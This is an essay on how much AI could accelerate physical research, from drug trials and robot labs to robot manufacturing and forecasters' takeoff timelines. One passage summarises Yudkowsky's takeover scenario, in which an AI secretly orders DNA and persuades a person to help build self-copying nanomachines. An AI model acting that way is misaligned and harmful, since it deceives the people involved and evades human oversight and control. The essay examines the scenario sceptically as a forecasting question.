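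The weakness of the formula is that *f* can change. Suppose a material needs 50 rounds of development, each with one week of analysis and three weeks in the laboratory, for a total of 200 weeks. Instant analysis would cut this to 150 weeks, a speed-up of only 1.3. But if the AI also chose its experiments so well that it needed only 10 rounds, the work would take 30 weeks, a speed-up of nearly 7, even though each experiment would still last three weeks.

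Duraisamy acknowledges that the proportions could shift once AI passes some threshold, much like Amodei's point about the long run. A fair estimate of *f* therefore has to count every delay that a better process could remove, including many that look purely physical today.

AI's success can also push *f* the other way. If AI produces ten times as many promising drugs, they will compete for the same hospitals, volunteers and factories, and the queues could get longer. The typical drug's lag might then lengthen even as the number of new drugs grows.

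### An AI-designed drug

Rentosertib is a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI both to choose the protein the drug blocks and to design the molecule, so the drug's history shows how much time AI has saved so far.

| Stage | Dates | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the target and designing the drug | 2019 to early 2021 | 1.5 years |
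| Safety tests in animals and preparation for trials | Early 2021 to early 2022 | 1 year |
| Phase 1, safety in healthy volunteers | Early 2022 to mid-2023 | 1 year or more |
| Phase 2a, a small trial in patients | Mid-2023 to late 2024 | 1.5 years |
| Wait before the first Phase 3 dose | Late 2024 to September 2026 | Nearly 2 years |
| Phase 3 and approval | September 2026 to 2029 or 2030, if things go well | 3–4 years |

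Insilico says that finding a target and designing a drug ordinarily takes two and a half to four years. If those steps had taken four years, the whole project would have lasted about 13 years instead of 10 or 11, so AI sped it up by a factor of about 1.2. Discovery would have taken roughly 30% of the 13 years, so even instant discovery would have sped up the project by a factor of no more than 1.4.

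The drug could still fail. In the Phase 2a trial, 71 patients took rentosertib or a placebo for 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose by an average of about 98 millilitres in the group on the highest dose and fell by about 20 in the placebo group. The results are encouraging, but each group had fewer than 20 people. Phase 3 trials for this disease usually follow each patient for about a year, because the lungs deteriorate slowly.

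A more capable AI could save time in the later stages too. Some of the wait before a Phase 3 trial is usually spent on planning, paperwork and finding hospitals, and AI could help with all of these. Better drugs could also be tested on fewer patients. The number needed falls with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. Smaller trials would shorten recruitment but not the year of follow-up, unless regulators accepted an earlier sign of benefit, such as a change in a blood test.

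AI might help most by preventing failures. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials are never approved. If AI doubled the success rate, the same number of trials would produce twice as many treatments, although each one would take as long as before. We can't judge from rentosertib whether this is happening, since it is only one drug and researchers chose to write about it because it did well.

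### What automated laboratories have achieved

In an automated laboratory, robots carry out the experiments and software uses the results to choose the next ones. In 2020 Andrew Cooper's group at the University of Liverpool reported that a mobile robot had run 688 experiments in eight days, with almost no human help. The robot tested mixtures that use light to produce hydrogen from water, and the best was six times as active as the first ones. A person would have needed months to do the same work.

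The result is a gain in *f*, because the robot sped up the laboratory work as well as the analysis. But the task was to find a better mixture of known ingredients, which a quick and simple measurement could test. Nobody had to show that the mixture would last for years or that a factory could make it cheaply.

When robots speed up experiments, having experts check the results can become the new bottleneck. In 2023 researchers in Berkeley, California, reported that in 17 days their robotic laboratory, the A-Lab, had made 41 of the 58 computer-predicted materials it attempted. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and other chemists re-examined the data. They argued that the automatic analysis had misread many of the X-ray measurements, and concluded that the A-Lab had not discovered any new materials.

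### Can simulation replace experiments?

Robots would matter less if an AI could predict the results of experiments without running them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks people need so many experiments largely because they learn so little from each one. In a 2008 essay he wrote that a superintelligence watching a video of a falling apple would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame.

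His best-known takeover scenario applies this view to nanotechnology. An AI designs proteins on a computer, orders the matching DNA from a commercial laboratory and persuades someone to mix the ingredients. The proteins assemble themselves into tiny machines, which build stronger machines from diamond-like materials that then copy themselves using sunlight and air. Bacteria already copy themselves, so self-copying machines of some kind are clearly possible, but it is doubtful whether an AI could get a new kind to work with hardly any trial and error.

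Physicists know the equations that govern atoms and electrons, but solving them exactly is infeasible for all but the smallest systems, so chemists use approximations. With the most popular one, density functional theory, doubling the size of the system makes the calculation take about 8 times as long. With a more accurate method that chemists often treat as the benchmark, doubling the size makes it take about 128 times as long. Density functional theory also handles the weak attraction between molecules poorly unless researchers add corrections, and the tiny machines would depend heavily on such forces.

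Mechanosynthesis researchers have already run into this problem. Freitas and Merkle's simulations contradicted each other, and CBN's calculations did not show how reliably its tool would leave carbon on silicon. A better calculation might have predicted the tool's success. But an AI would have to know which calculations to trust, and for unfamiliar surfaces it would have few measurements to check them against.

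Simulation has replaced a lot of laboratory work in at least one area. Working out the shape of a single protein once took a doctoral project, and the AI system AlphaFold can now predict one in seconds. But AlphaFold learned from structures that scientists had already measured, and Duraisamy estimates that those measurements took about 100,000 years of doctoral work. AI weather forecasts likewise depend on more than fifty years of work on simulations and methods for combining them with sensor data. Nobody has a comparable collection of results for diamond-like machines.

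Defenders of a fast timeline have some good replies. An AI doesn't have to predict everything, because it can choose designs whose behaviour is easy to calculate. It could run many experiments at once and learn more from each. It may also not need diamond. Cotra thinks that an AI could direct people and robots in ordinary biology laboratories to make small, partly biological machines that copy themselves, and that nobody can confidently rule this out. Lee accepts that enough smart AIs would probably work something out eventually, but thinks it might take decades.

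Yudkowsky's claim that a handful of experiments would be enough has little support in the record. The more modest claim that AI could do decades of neglected research in a few years is much more plausible in this field, because few experimenters have ever worked in it. Each attempt to place an atom is also short compared with a clinical trial, so *f* could be high. The work would still need special molecules, microscopes and people or robots to look after them. An AI trying to do this in secret would run a serious risk of discovery, but one openly supported by a company or government would not.

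### How quickly could robots build more robots?

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) is a rough research note on how fast AI could expand physical production. It divides this expansion into three stages: people following AI instructions, then robots that build more robots, and finally nanotechnology.

The first stage needs no new machines, so the capability lag for robots wouldn't delay it. Workers would wear cameras and earpieces, and AI would tell them what to do. Forethought estimates that better instructions could double the output of a typical worker, better management could triple the output of a typical firm, and office workers who moved to manual jobs could double the workforce. Multiplying these gives a factor of 12, which the note rounds to about 10. This is probably too high, because the best firms also have better equipment and products, which AI advice can't give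 to everyone at once.

For the second stage, Forethought uses two methods to estimate how long the first doubling of the robot population would take. One compares the value of factories and machines with the value of what they produce in a year. American manufacturers in 2022 had physical capital worth about twice their annual output, so in two years they could in principle produce as much capital as they started with. Good AI management might shorten this time to a year or less.

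The other method is to calculate how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. A robot that costs $100,000 and does work worth $240,000 a year would take five months. Robot makers would also have to build new factories, and building them very quickly is expensive, so the note raises the estimate to between one and two years. It then halves that range on the assumption that AI would replace the expensive human designers and managers. For comparison, the number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double.

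Growth would speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Based on how costs have fallen in other industries, Forethought expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate itself doubles. The table shows what this implies if the first doubling takes a year.

| Doublings needed for the growth rate to double | Time until the robots double every six or seven weeks | Increase in the number of robots by then |
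|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.75 years | 8 times |
| 3 | 5.25 years | About 500 times |
| 5 | 8.75 years | About 33,000 times |

Forethought uses rats as a cautious guide to how fast complex machines could ever copy themselves. A rat population takes about six weeks to double in good conditions. The result depends heavily on the starting speed. In the middle case, a first doubling time of two years instead of one would add six years.

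A more serious problem is that the calculation skips the capability lag, because it begins when AI can already control robots as well as people control their bodies. If robots can't reliably clean a kitchen until the late 2030s, they are unlikely to run mines and chip factories before then. AI might shorten that wait by speeding up robotics research, but the doubling times are not evidence that it would.

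Poor durability could also prevent the growth. Lee gives the example of a robot that has to go back to the factory after a week because an elbow motor has worn out. If building a robot takes a year of robot labour and each robot lasts six months, the population will shrink. If repairs take up half of the robots' time, the population will take twice as long to double.

### Where recent forecasters disagree

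The most prominent forecasts from late 2026 differ mainly about software. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who work with the AI Futures Project, expect AI to become able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. Their estimates of the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. They relied most on METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as the historical rate. They attribute a 1.7-fold acceleration to AI itself. If that is right, AI must already be speeding up at least 41% of the development process, by Amdahl's law.

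Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more sceptical. In a discussion with Kokotajlo reported in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. They disagreed mostly about whether AI can keep improving itself with a fixed supply of chips and data. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but he expects AI in 2027 to be able to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Neither forecast depends much on the lags of past physical technologies.

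Cotra and Lee disagree much more about the physical world. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within 10 years. Lee, who proposed the 30-year rule for breakthroughs in computing, gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10 to 20% chance it will never happen.

Cotra and Lee agree that robots with arms and legs already exist and are not yet very useful. Cotra thinks the main problem is the AI that controls them, so better AI could make existing robot bodies valuable quite suddenly. Lee thinks the bodies are also inadequate, especially the hands, and expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to get from a fully capable prototype to hundreds of millions of affordable, repairable robots. He cites a company whose delivery robots seemed ready to spread everywhere when he saw them on a university campus. Six years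 later the company had grown, but the robots were still far from common.

Lee and Cotra also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, and suspects that other people might need decades to restart production. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this kind of work because it is profitable, and that a capable enough AI could learn the rest by trial and error. The time this takes would again depend on how long each trial lasts and how many trials the AI needs.

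Epoch AI thinks arguments about AI takeoff need more engineering detail. It recommends precisely defining one technology, specifying the number of AIs, their speed and the equipment they control, and then estimating how long they would need to build it. This estimate can be useful even if nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do. If a billion AIs with the skill of top human experts could build the technology within a few years, more capable AIs could too. If they couldn't, the debate can focus on which additional abilities would make the difference.

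In the only public example Epoch AI knows of, Damon Binder designed a simple solar power system for an economy with plenty of robot labour and found that it could double in size within weeks. A similar study of mechanosynthesis would have to estimate how many rounds of experiments the AI needs and how long each one takes. A thousand rounds in sequence would take about three years at a day each and 19 years at a week each. An AI that needed only a hundred rounds could finish in about two years even at a week each. Most of the disagreement about nanotechnology is over whether a hundred rounds is realistic.
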